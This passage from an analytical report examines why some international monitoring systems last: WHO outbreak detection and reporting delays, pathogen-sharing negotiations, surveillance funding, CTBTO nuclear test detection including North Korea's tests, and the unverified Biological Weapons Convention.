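| Emergency declared | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 | 17 May 2026 |
| First infection to recognition | About 3 months | About 4 weeks | About 3 months |
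| Recognition to declaration | 139 days | 30 days | 2 days |

The West African epidemic began with a small child in Meliandou, a village in Guinea. On 24 January 2014 a local health worker told district officials about several deaths from severe diarrhoea. Investigators suspected cholera, and a laboratory in France did not identify Ebola until March. WHO published the news on 23 March. The Regulations could achieve little more after that, and most of the delay was still to come. On 31 March the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman disputed the description the next day. In June, WHO officials worried that declaring an emergency would anger the affected governments and harm their economies, according to internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. By the time WHO declared an emergency, the countries had reported 1,711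 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

The first signal of COVID-19 came quickly. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. Somebody leaked it, and ProMED published a request for information that night. The commission announced 27 cases the next day, and WHO's office in China found the announcement on the commission's website. A cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia arguably already met the first two Annex 2 tests. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January. China's reply, which reported 44 patients, came on 3 January, a day later than the Regulations allow.

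WHO now knew about the outbreak but not whether the disease passed easily from person to person. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome in the first days of January, but it became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. On 14 January WHO was still repeating a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that people infected one another. Chinese officials did not confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided, and it advised against declaring an international emergency. It changed its advice on 30 January, when there were about 7,800 confirmed cases worldwide and infections in 18 countries outside China.

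A review panel that WHO set up at its members' request concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come by 22 January, only eight days earlier than it did. The panel was more critical of governments' response in February, when many waited to see what would happen even though WHO had already issued its highest alarm. Several acted only after 11 March, when Tedros first called the outbreak a "pandemic", a term that had no legal meaning in the Regulations then.

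In a 2020 modelling study in *Nature*, Lai and colleagues estimated that the same controls would have prevented 66 per cent of the cases within China if they had begun a week earlier, and 95 per cent if they had begun three weeks earlier. The estimate assumes that officials would have imposed equally strict controls with much less evidence of danger, which is doubtful.

In 2026 WHO cut the time between recognition and declaration to two days, but health workers took about as long to recognise the outbreak as they had in 2014. They had attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026). Laboratory staff tested for the common Zaire strain and, when the results were negative, did not at first send the samples for further tests. WHO used genetic sequencing to estimate that the outbreak began in February,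 but some other estimates are earlier. The start date is still disputed, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026).

By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) describes transmission as still high. Late detection contributed to the outbreak's scale, as did armed conflict, strikes by unpaid health workers, and the lack of an approved vaccine.

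### Why governments keep quiet

The Congolese delay seems to have come mainly from mistaken diagnoses, and WHO praised the government's frankness. Other governments have had reasons to hide outbreaks. A cholera epidemic in 1991 cost Peru roughly $770 million in lost trade and tourism. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus within days of identifying it. The United States, Britain and the European Union promptly restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating elsewhere. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in genetic sequencing.

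A simple model shows what a government might weigh. It does better by reporting an outbreak if

B + G + q × (R + P) > R

R is the loss from travel and trade restrictions, and q is the chance that the outbreak becomes known anyway. P is the extra loss of trust if the government is found to have hidden it. G is the extra harm at home from fighting the outbreak without foreign help, and B is whatever the country receives in return for its information.

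Suppose R is $1 billion, P is $300 million and q is 0.3. The expected cost of exposure is then $390 million, so a government that cares only about money stays silent unless B and G together exceed $610 million. If q rises to 0.9, the expected cost is $1.17 billion, and reporting is the better choice even with nothing in return. ProMED and similar services find outbreaks, but their greatest benefit is probably that they make concealment less likely to succeed.

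In the model, a government is a single decision-maker, but a local official may fear an angry superior more than a national trade loss. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on 3 January 2020 for warning colleagues about the new illness. National trade concerns may have had little to do with the reprimand.

The Regulations are meant to reduce R. A country that goes beyond WHO's recommendations and significantly disrupts traffic must give WHO its reasons, but it faces no penalty if the reasons are poor. In May 2026 WHO advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel and trade over Ebola, saying these measures "have no basis in science". It argued that closures send people to unofficial crossings where nobody checks them. WHO may be right, but ministers under pressure at home can ignore its advice, so the remaining option is to raise B.

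### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Indonesia forced this issue around the beginning of 2007, when it stopped sharing virus samples with WHO's influenza network. It had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and it had sent samples to the network for years without charge before learning that an Australian company had made an experimental vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians probably couldn't have afforded the vaccine, and in a pandemic richer countries would have bought the first doses. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that the viruses belonged to the country where they were found.

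Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including itself, because a vaccine made without its samples might not match the strain that caused a pandemic. But Indonesia's complaint was hard to dismiss. The network had relied on poor countries to share samples out of goodwill while others sold the products made from them, and Indonesia had shown that it could stop sharing.

WHO's members settled the matter in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agree to share influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. Vaccine manufacturers that receive them sign contracts with WHO, usually promising to donate or reserve a share of the vaccine they make in a pandemic, typically about a tenth. Companies that use the network also pay it a combined $28 million a year, half its running costs at 2010 levels. This gives the laboratories an income that does not depend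 on parliamentary votes. The vaccine promises remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, would extend the bargain to other dangerous pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Governments can't begin to ratify the agreement until they adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is meant to contain the details. They missed the first deadline for the annex, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year.

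*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The African countries and the European Union both want a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and legally binding contracts. They disagree on who holds the samples and genetic data, and on when a company's obligations begin. Under the African proposal, samples and data stay with the country or region that supplied them, and a manufacturer must sign a contract with WHO before it gets access. Speaking for the African countries in November, Algeria criticised a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

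Once a virus has spread beyond one country, a company can get a sample or its genetic sequence from somewhere else. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing note for the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, argues that control over samples therefore gives countries little reliable leverage, while restrictions on access slow the research that everyone needs. Love would attach the obligations to permission to sell the finished product, which every manufacturer needs, wherever it found the virus. Pakistan's delegates answered a similar point by saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. They may be right about trust, since countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return, but Love's proposal deals better with a company that never signs a contract.

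Influenza was also an easier case because it already had a network, an established vaccine industry and companies that wanted its viruses every year. For an unknown pathogen, negotiators have to divide up a product that does not yet exist among companies they can't yet name. They have not settled which pathogens to cover, and in September they were still discussing whether to exclude influenza, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Talks in November ended without a text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Even if they meet that target, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

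Changes to the International Health Regulations have moved much faster. WHO's members adopted amendments in June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", in response to the confusion of early 2020. In May 2026 Tedros found that the Ebola epidemic did not reach that level.

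The difference in speed comes largely from the legal procedure. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, explains that amendments to the Regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, binds only countries that ratify it. The opt-out rule therefore binds governments that delay or pay no attention, but not one that is determined to opt out. The United States was the first to propose revisions, with support from forty other countries, and *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) records its approval of the result. A new administration rejected the amendments in July 2025 (RNZ, 2025).

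### Panic and neglect

Funding for disease surveillance rises after an epidemic and then falls. WHO cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, just before the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In December 2014, at the height of the epidemic, the US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds. Some of this paid for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to strengthen surveillance abroad. By early 2018 that money was running out, and the agency prepared to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries.

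The American programme PREDICT had a similar end. From 2009 it spent about $200 million looking in wild animals for viruses that might infect people, and its researchers identified more than 900 new ones. It also trained thousands of people and strengthened some 60 laboratories. The United States Agency for International Development let the fieldwork end in September 2019, about three months before the first reports from Wuhan. In April 2020 the agency gave the programme a six-month extension worth $2.3 million.

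PREDICT would not necessarily have stopped COVID-19. The virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in 2018 that cataloguing animal viruses reveals little about which one will start a pandemic, and that the money would be better spent monitoring people for infections. A stronger argument for continuing PREDICT is that its trained staff and laboratories would have been useful for almost any disease. Its basic weakness was that it was a project with an end date. Its $125 million successor, DEEP VZN, began in 2021 and ended early, in 2023, after critics warned that collecting unknown viruses could cause an accident.

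GPHIN failed in another way. Canada's government kept the network and its analysts, but managers increasingly directed it towards domestic concerns and began requiring senior approval for its international alerts. According to *The Globe and Mail*, it sent an alert in May 2019 and then none for more than a year. Its analysts noticed the reports from Wuhan at the end of December and put them in a daily bulletin for Canadian officials, but no alert went out to subscribers abroad. Of the five tests of permanence, GPHIN still passed the ones on budget and staff but failed the one on a set route from warning to decision. Vaccine makers rely on the influenza network every February, but nobody outside Canada relied on GPHIN's alerts on a fixed date, so the lack of alerts caused little protest until a reporter discovered it.

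ProMED, which helped reveal both SARS and COVID-19, depends on donations and has never had a secure income. In 2023 the professional society that runs it ran short of money and proposed charging subscribers, and 21 moderators suspended work in a dispute partly over unpaid fees. No government had a duty to keep the service running.

WHO's largest loss of funding since then came from the American withdrawal, which President Trump ordered on his first day back in office in January 2025 and which took effect a year later. The United States had been the biggest contributor, giving about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023. The administration claimed, among other reasons, that WHO had ignored a warning from Taiwan in December 2019. The timeline only partly supports this. WHO asked China about the outbreak within a day of learning of it, but was then slow to question what China said.

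WHO cut its core budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to 林's report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026). It cut its headquarters departments from 76 to 34 and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. Tedros told staff the year was the hardest in WHO's history. By September 2026 he was denying that WHO was in crisis and ruling out another round of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

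It is uncertain whether the cuts delayed the detection of Ebola in 2026. Some experts suspected they had, but Tedros said in May that it was too early to tell. The wrong laboratory test and the confusion with malaria would have caused delay even in a well-funded year, though better-equipped local laboratories might have corrected the mistake sooner.

China has promised $500 million over five years, but 17 months after the announcement 林 found no record of specific payments. China is now the largest payer of WHO's compulsory membership dues, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026), but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025. For years, dues supplied less than a fifth of WHO's budget. Donors decided how to use most of the rest and could stop giving without breaking any rule. In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise dues in stages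 until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. Germany's draft budget for 2027 would slightly raise its dues to WHO but cut its spending on global health and crisis preparedness, as Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*.

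## How did a test ban that is not in force get a worldwide detection network?

CTBTO bills its members for nearly all of its budget, and most of them pay, even though the test-ban treaty has never taken effect. WHO, by contrast, has to persuade donors to provide much of its money. CTBTO's budget funds a detection network that scientists began to design in 1958, before anyone had negotiated a test ban.

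### Scientists before diplomats

In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests turned much of the public against nuclear testing, but neither superpower trusted the other to stop. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first find out whether anyone could detect cheating, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries took part, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account from the CIA's archives, calls it in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

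The delegates spent 30 sessions discussing sound waves, seismic waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. They agreed that only seismic waves would reveal an explosion deep enough to trap its debris, so the need to detect underground tests largely determined the number of stations. Console writes in *The GSE Story* that the British team suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers. In their final report, the delegates adopted a network of this size, added ten ships, and judged that the network could identify most explosions above about 5 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

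This estimate relied heavily on a single American underground nuclear test, carried out in Nevada the year before. Within two months of the conference, new American tests showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. By then, as Time reported, Soviet negotiators had embraced the plan for 180 stations, and for months they refused to listen to the new evidence. The scientists had agreed quickly, but once their provisional estimate was in a joint report, the negotiators used it as a bargaining position.

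The American government responded by paying for better seismology. *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explains that the government's policy was to sign a ban only if an effective control system policed it. Vela Uniform, a research programme under the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, helped raise American funding for seismology roughly thirtyfold in about three years.

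The government also gave standard instruments to observatories abroad. *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020) counts 75 of these stations by 1964 and 120 at the network's peak, though the Eastern Bloc, China and France stayed out. Academic seismologists used the records to locate earthquakes precisely along ocean ridges and trenches, and their results provided some of the best evidence for plate tectonics. The stations were therefore useful whether or not countries agreed to a test ban.

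These improvements came too late for the first treaty. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. Richards and Zavales write that people at the time generally thought seismology was not good enough to monitor underground tests.

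In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. Its job was to design an international exchange of seismic data, and it had no power to judge whether any country had tested a weapon. This narrow mandate probably helped the group keep meeting after test-ban talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain collapsed in 1980.

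It also ran three large trials. In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of waves, over the communication lines of the world's weather services. A second trial in 1991 added complete recordings of the waves. The third began in January 1995 with continuous data from some stations and a prototype data centre near Washington. Negotiations on a full ban had started a year earlier, so diplomats could write an already partly built system into their treaty.

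### A preparation without an end date

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its negotiators worked by consensus, and their talks ended without it on 9 August 1996, as Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later*. India objected that the nuclear powers had made no firm promise to disarm. Australia then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

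The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. The rule was meant to keep these countries from staying outside, but it lets any one of them block the treaty. CTBTO (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

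The treaty also requires the verification system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so someone had to build the network beforehand. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff began work in Vienna the following March. The commission's task ends when the treaty enters into force, so the deadlock over ratification has kept the commission in existence for thirty years. In that time it has built most of the network and run it in "provisional operation".

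### What the stations record

The completed network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 307 of them (293 stations and 14 laboratories).

| Facility | Planned | Certified | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Waves in the ground, reported continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Waves in the ground, reported on request |
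| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |
| Laboratory | 16 | 14 | Samples from the radionuclide stations |

Eleven stations are enough for the oceans because sound can travel thousands of kilometres through a deep layer of water. The radionuclide stations draw air through filters and measure its radioactivity. Some also test for xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks in the rock. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of its different forms and use weather records to trace where the air might have come from.

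Software at the data centre in Vienna works out which signals at different stations came from the same event. In 2025 experts from the member states approved a newer program, NET-VISA, as the starting point for the analysts' review. It compares possible sets of events by how well they explain the signals. The centre sends raw data and analysis to member states, which draw their own conclusions.

The CTBTO's right to these data is weaker than the network's size suggests, because only 42 of the 89 host countries have a facility agreement in force with it. Hosts must also pay for the upkeep of their auxiliary seismic stations, which some poorer countries struggle to do.

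### Explosion or earthquake?

An underground explosion can look much like a small earthquake, and the network detects tens of thousands of earthquakes a year. Analysts start with the location. An event 50 km down can't be a weapons test, since nobody can put a bomb that deep.

In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had tested a weapon on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists placed the event, which had a magnitude of about 3.5, under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 km from the test site. A panel advising the CIA concluded later that year that it had not been a nuclear explosion.

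If the location is plausible for a test, analysts look at what kind of movement produced the waves. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is outwards in some directions and inwards in others. Background noise often hides this first movement when an event is small.

Comparing two magnitudes is usually more reliable. Body-wave magnitude measures waves that pass through the Earth's interior, while surface-wave magnitude measures slower, longer waves that travel along the surface. An earthquake generally involves a larger area of rock and lasts longer than an explosion, so it produces stronger surface waves. If an earthquake and an explosion both have a body-wave magnitude of 5, the earthquake's surface-wave magnitude may also be near 5, but the explosion's is more likely to be 4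 or less.

The method does not always separate explosions clearly from earthquakes. North Korea's first two tests produced surface waves strong enough to place the tests close to the earthquake range. When an event is too small to produce measurable surface waves, analysts instead compare its compression and shear waves at nearby stations, because explosions produce relatively weak shear waves.

Analysts can't tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one by seismic waves alone. They also need radioactive debris, unless the explosion is too large for chemical explosives to be a plausible cause.

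### How small a test can hide?

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its body-wave magnitude. A standard relation for hard, stable rock, based on Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. Every tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude.

The constant 4.45 depends on the geology. In Nevada it is about 0.4 lower, because hot rock beneath the test site absorbs more of the waves. This difference caused a diplomatic dispute in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, but the uncorrected Nevada relation would put its yield at roughly 510 kilotons. American officials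 applied a correction, but many seismologists argued that it was too small. Joint measurements at both countries' test sites in 1988 supported the seismologists.

A country could also try to hide a test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. In solid rock, an explosion crushes the material around it and sends out strong waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads across the walls, which flex and spring back, so the waves are much weaker. The United States tested this method in a Mississippi salt dome, where a 5.3-kiloton explosion in 1964 created a cavity about 34 metres across. Two years later, scientists set off a 0.38-kiloton device inside it, and the signals were about 70 times weaker than they would have been in solid salt.

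If a muffled 1-kiloton test looks like an explosion one seventieth the size, the relation gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(1/70), or about 3.1. This may be too high. Seismologists usually apply the factor of 70 to wave height, which lowers the magnitude by log₁₀(70), or 1.85, to 2.6. The answers differ because the relation comes mainly from larger explosions and may be inaccurate for very small ones.

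CTBTO says its network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, which corresponds to magnitude 4.2 in hard rock. This figure is cautious, because across much of Europe, Asia and North America the stations can usually detect events of about magnitude 3.5, or about 50 tons in hard rock. A 1-kiloton test in solid rock would therefore be easy to detect, but a fully muffled one could fall below even the magnitude 3.5 limit.

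Muffling an explosion is hard. To fully muffle a 1-kiloton explosion, a country would need a cavity about 50 metres across, with a volume of roughly 65,000 cubic metres, and the required volume grows in proportion to the yield. The builders would have to hide the excavation from satellites and prevent gas from leaking out. Seismometers outside the CTBTO's network might also be closer to the site and detect the test. These obstacles make a secret test of several kilotons very risky, but they matter much less for a test of a few tons.

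### North Korea's six tests

CTBTO's stations detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea has announced. The yields below come from the hard-rock relation.

| Date | Magnitude | Calculated yield, kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 |

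Most published yield estimates for North Korea's first five tests are higher, often at least double. North Korea buried the devices deep inside a mountain, which weakens the signal from a given yield. Estimates for the 2017 test are mostly between 100 and 250 kilotons.

The radioactive evidence was less consistent. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon that matched a release from North Korea. A station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon in April 2013, 55 days after the February test. The CTBTO could not firmly link any radioactive material to the other four tests. Governments had little doubt about them because the seismic signals came from the same site and North Korea announced the tests.

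North Korea's tests were fairly easy to detect because it used one known site and apparently did not muffle the explosions. By contrast, India announced explosions of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons on 13 May 1998, but seismologists abroad found no signal from them. The devices were in loose sand, which transmits seismic waves poorly, and the CTBTO's network was only partly built. If India's figures are right, a small test can go undetected even without a special cavity to muffle it.

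### Why members pay

The commission sends each country a bill based largely on the size of its economy, which limits free-riding. A country that falls far enough behind on its payments loses its vote. The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million (The Washington Times, 2007). It was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, and officials in Vienna feared that other countries would copy it.

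The strongest reason to pay is probably that the network provides information no country could collect alone. The network has stations in Russia and China, where the United States would find it hard to install its own. Countries without spy satellites receive the same data as the nuclear powers, so they can check an accusation for themselves. An American share of 22 per cent would cost about $31 million a year, much less than a single intelligence satellite.

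Civil uses also help build support for the network. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had agreements to use the data in tsunami warnings. The radionuclide stations tracked material from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and the infrasound stations recorded the Chelyabinsk asteroid in 2013. At a 2025 conference, Germany called the network a "smoke detector" and stressed its warnings of earthquakes and tsunamis, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*.

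These routine services are probably worth less than those of the influenza network, because tsunami centres can also use many other seismic stations. The civil uses matter most for countries that worry little about nuclear tests but still have to host stations and pay dues.

CTBTO's finances have recently become less secure. Its budget, which is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million for 2026, is flat despite inflation. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with roughly 94 to 95 per cent a year earlier. If the dues matched the budget, about $13 million plus €9.5 million was still unpaid.

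The United States accounts for at least part of the gap. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that the United States had paid only part of its 2025 dues, while 104 countries, including China and Russia, had paid in full. By 23 August 2026, 95 countries had paid their 2026 dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid some. The United States was on neither list, which suggests it had paid nothing towards 2026. Some of the unpaid money may simply have been late.

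Maintenance has suffered most visibly, because many of the instruments are getting old. In 2025 CTBTO had to make 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing. The EU (2025) agreed with CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, that a flat budget would have consequences for the stations. Member states let CTBTO keep $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, including $9.9 million for station upkeep, but this was a one-time source of money. In 2026 the EU asked CTBTO's staff to explain their contingency plans for the "current financial situation".

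### Accusations the data could not settle

CTBTO also cannot use one of the treaty's main tools, on-site inspections, until the treaty is in force. A member will then be able to request an inspection after a suspicious event. If at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve, inspectors can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for small aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gases, including argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock.

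The treaty moved further from entering into force in November 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification. President Putin said this would put Russia on the same footing as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. The Netherlands, speaking for a group of the treaty's supporters, expressed regret over the withdrawal at a conference in September 2025 (Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, 2025). The withdrawal has had little effect on the network so far. Russia remains a signatory, and in 2025 it hosted a training course for the operators of its own stations.

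On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later he claimed Russia and China were secretly testing underground. His energy secretary said the American plans did not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin told officials to prepare proposals for a possible return to testing. In September 2026, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that the Russian authorities blamed the United States because the treaty had not taken effect.

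The American accusation became more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and used muffling to hide such activity. China denied it. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, China's test site, about 720 km away. He thought the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining and was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion.

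Floyd said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the level at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear test. The CTBTO could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

The yield is also uncertain. Under the hard-rock relation, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about 5 tons in solid rock. If a cavity made the explosion look 70 times smaller, the real yield would be about 380 tons, or about 1.6 kilotons using the other way of applying the factor. These estimates cover both a modest chemical blast and a useful weapons test, though the relation is least reliable for events this small. The data therefore rule out a large, unmuffled test on that date but neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

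Some violations would be even harder to detect. A nuclear test that released only as much energy as a few kilograms of explosive could be done inside a steel vessel and produce hardly any signal outside it. The treaty bans even a test this small, but in practice the network can't enforce a complete ban.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a muffled nuclear test. The results may help analysts recognise muffled explosions, but an inspection could look for physical evidence at the site. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries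 practised an inspection in Namibia, according to *Kommersant*. It was the CTBTO's first full exercise of this kind since 2014.

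## Which conditions explain why some monitoring lasts?

CTBTO, NASA and WHO run monitoring systems that have little in common, but all three still collect data every day. They do so even though CTBTO has no right to carry out the inspections it rehearses, NASA is years behind its asteroid deadline, and WHO has lost a quarter of its staff.

| | Asteroids | Disease outbreaks | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
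| Signal | Moving points of light in telescope images | Unusual clusters of illness, laboratory results, news reports | Seismic waves, sound, radioactive particles and gases |
| Can anyone hide it? | No | A microbe can't, but a government can keep quiet | Yes, by muffling a test or keeping it very small |
| Legal basis | American statute of 2005 | Regulations that bind every WHO member that does not opt out | Preparatory commission for a treaty not yet in force |
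| Home | NASA | National health authorities and WHO | CTBTO |
| Payer | Mainly American taxpayers | Governments, donors and, for influenza, vaccine makers | Member states, according to the size of their economies |
| Everyday by-product | Discoveries about the solar system | Choice of strains for the next influenza vaccine | Earthquake data and tsunami warnings |
| Link to action | Notice to the White House, Congress and the UN, but no agreed mission | Declaration of an emergency, with advice that nobody has to follow | Data for governments, but no inspections yet |

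### The danger of studying only survivors

Comparing only the systems that lasted can be misleading, as research on American government agencies shows. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman examined 421 agencies and found that only 27 had closed, but his sample left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 no longer existed by the end of that period. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but the counts work out at 59 per cent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

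Lewis also estimated what affected an existing agency's risk of closing in a given year. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by the executive alone. The risk was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, since an agency's defenders then had fewer places to block its closure.

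Having a separate line in the federal budget lowered the estimated risk by about 13 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against treating a recurring budget line as a test of permanence, because Lewis used the line as a rough measure of an agency's size, not of how secure its funding was.

Closing an agency seldom ended its work. When President Eisenhower took office in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its functions to two other agencies. One complaint against the bureau was that it had published cotton price forecasts that some members of Congress disliked. A monitoring body can therefore be abolished because of what it reports, and an agency that takes over its measurements may give them lower priority.

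### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons, but no organisation checks whether its members comply. Its members came closest to creating one in 2001, during talks that had begun in 1995 on adding a verification protocol to the Convention. By that summer the chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under it, governments would have declared certain laboratories and factories, and a new international body would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations.

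*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries at the talks wanted to use Toth's text as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could make it acceptable.

The main technical difficulty was telling permitted work from forbidden work. The Convention bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory violates it depends largely on what its owners intend. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and scientists who develop defences against biological attack have to handle the same germs an attacker would use.

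Chemical weapons raise a similar problem because their ingredients have commercial uses, but inspectors can manage it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) explained that, for economic reasons, only a limited number of plants make these ingredients, which are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. Governments can therefore declare every plant, inspectors can visit each one regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. By contrast, the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant biological facilities, and the list changed frequently.

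Inspectors would have seen only a fraction of the relevant sites. Suppose a country has 10,000 such sites, declares 500 and receives ten random visits a year to the declared ones. A weapons laboratory placed at random among the 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a visit in any year, or about 1 in 100 over a decade. Inspectors who visited the laboratory might still find nothing, and a government with something to hide would choose an undeclared site.

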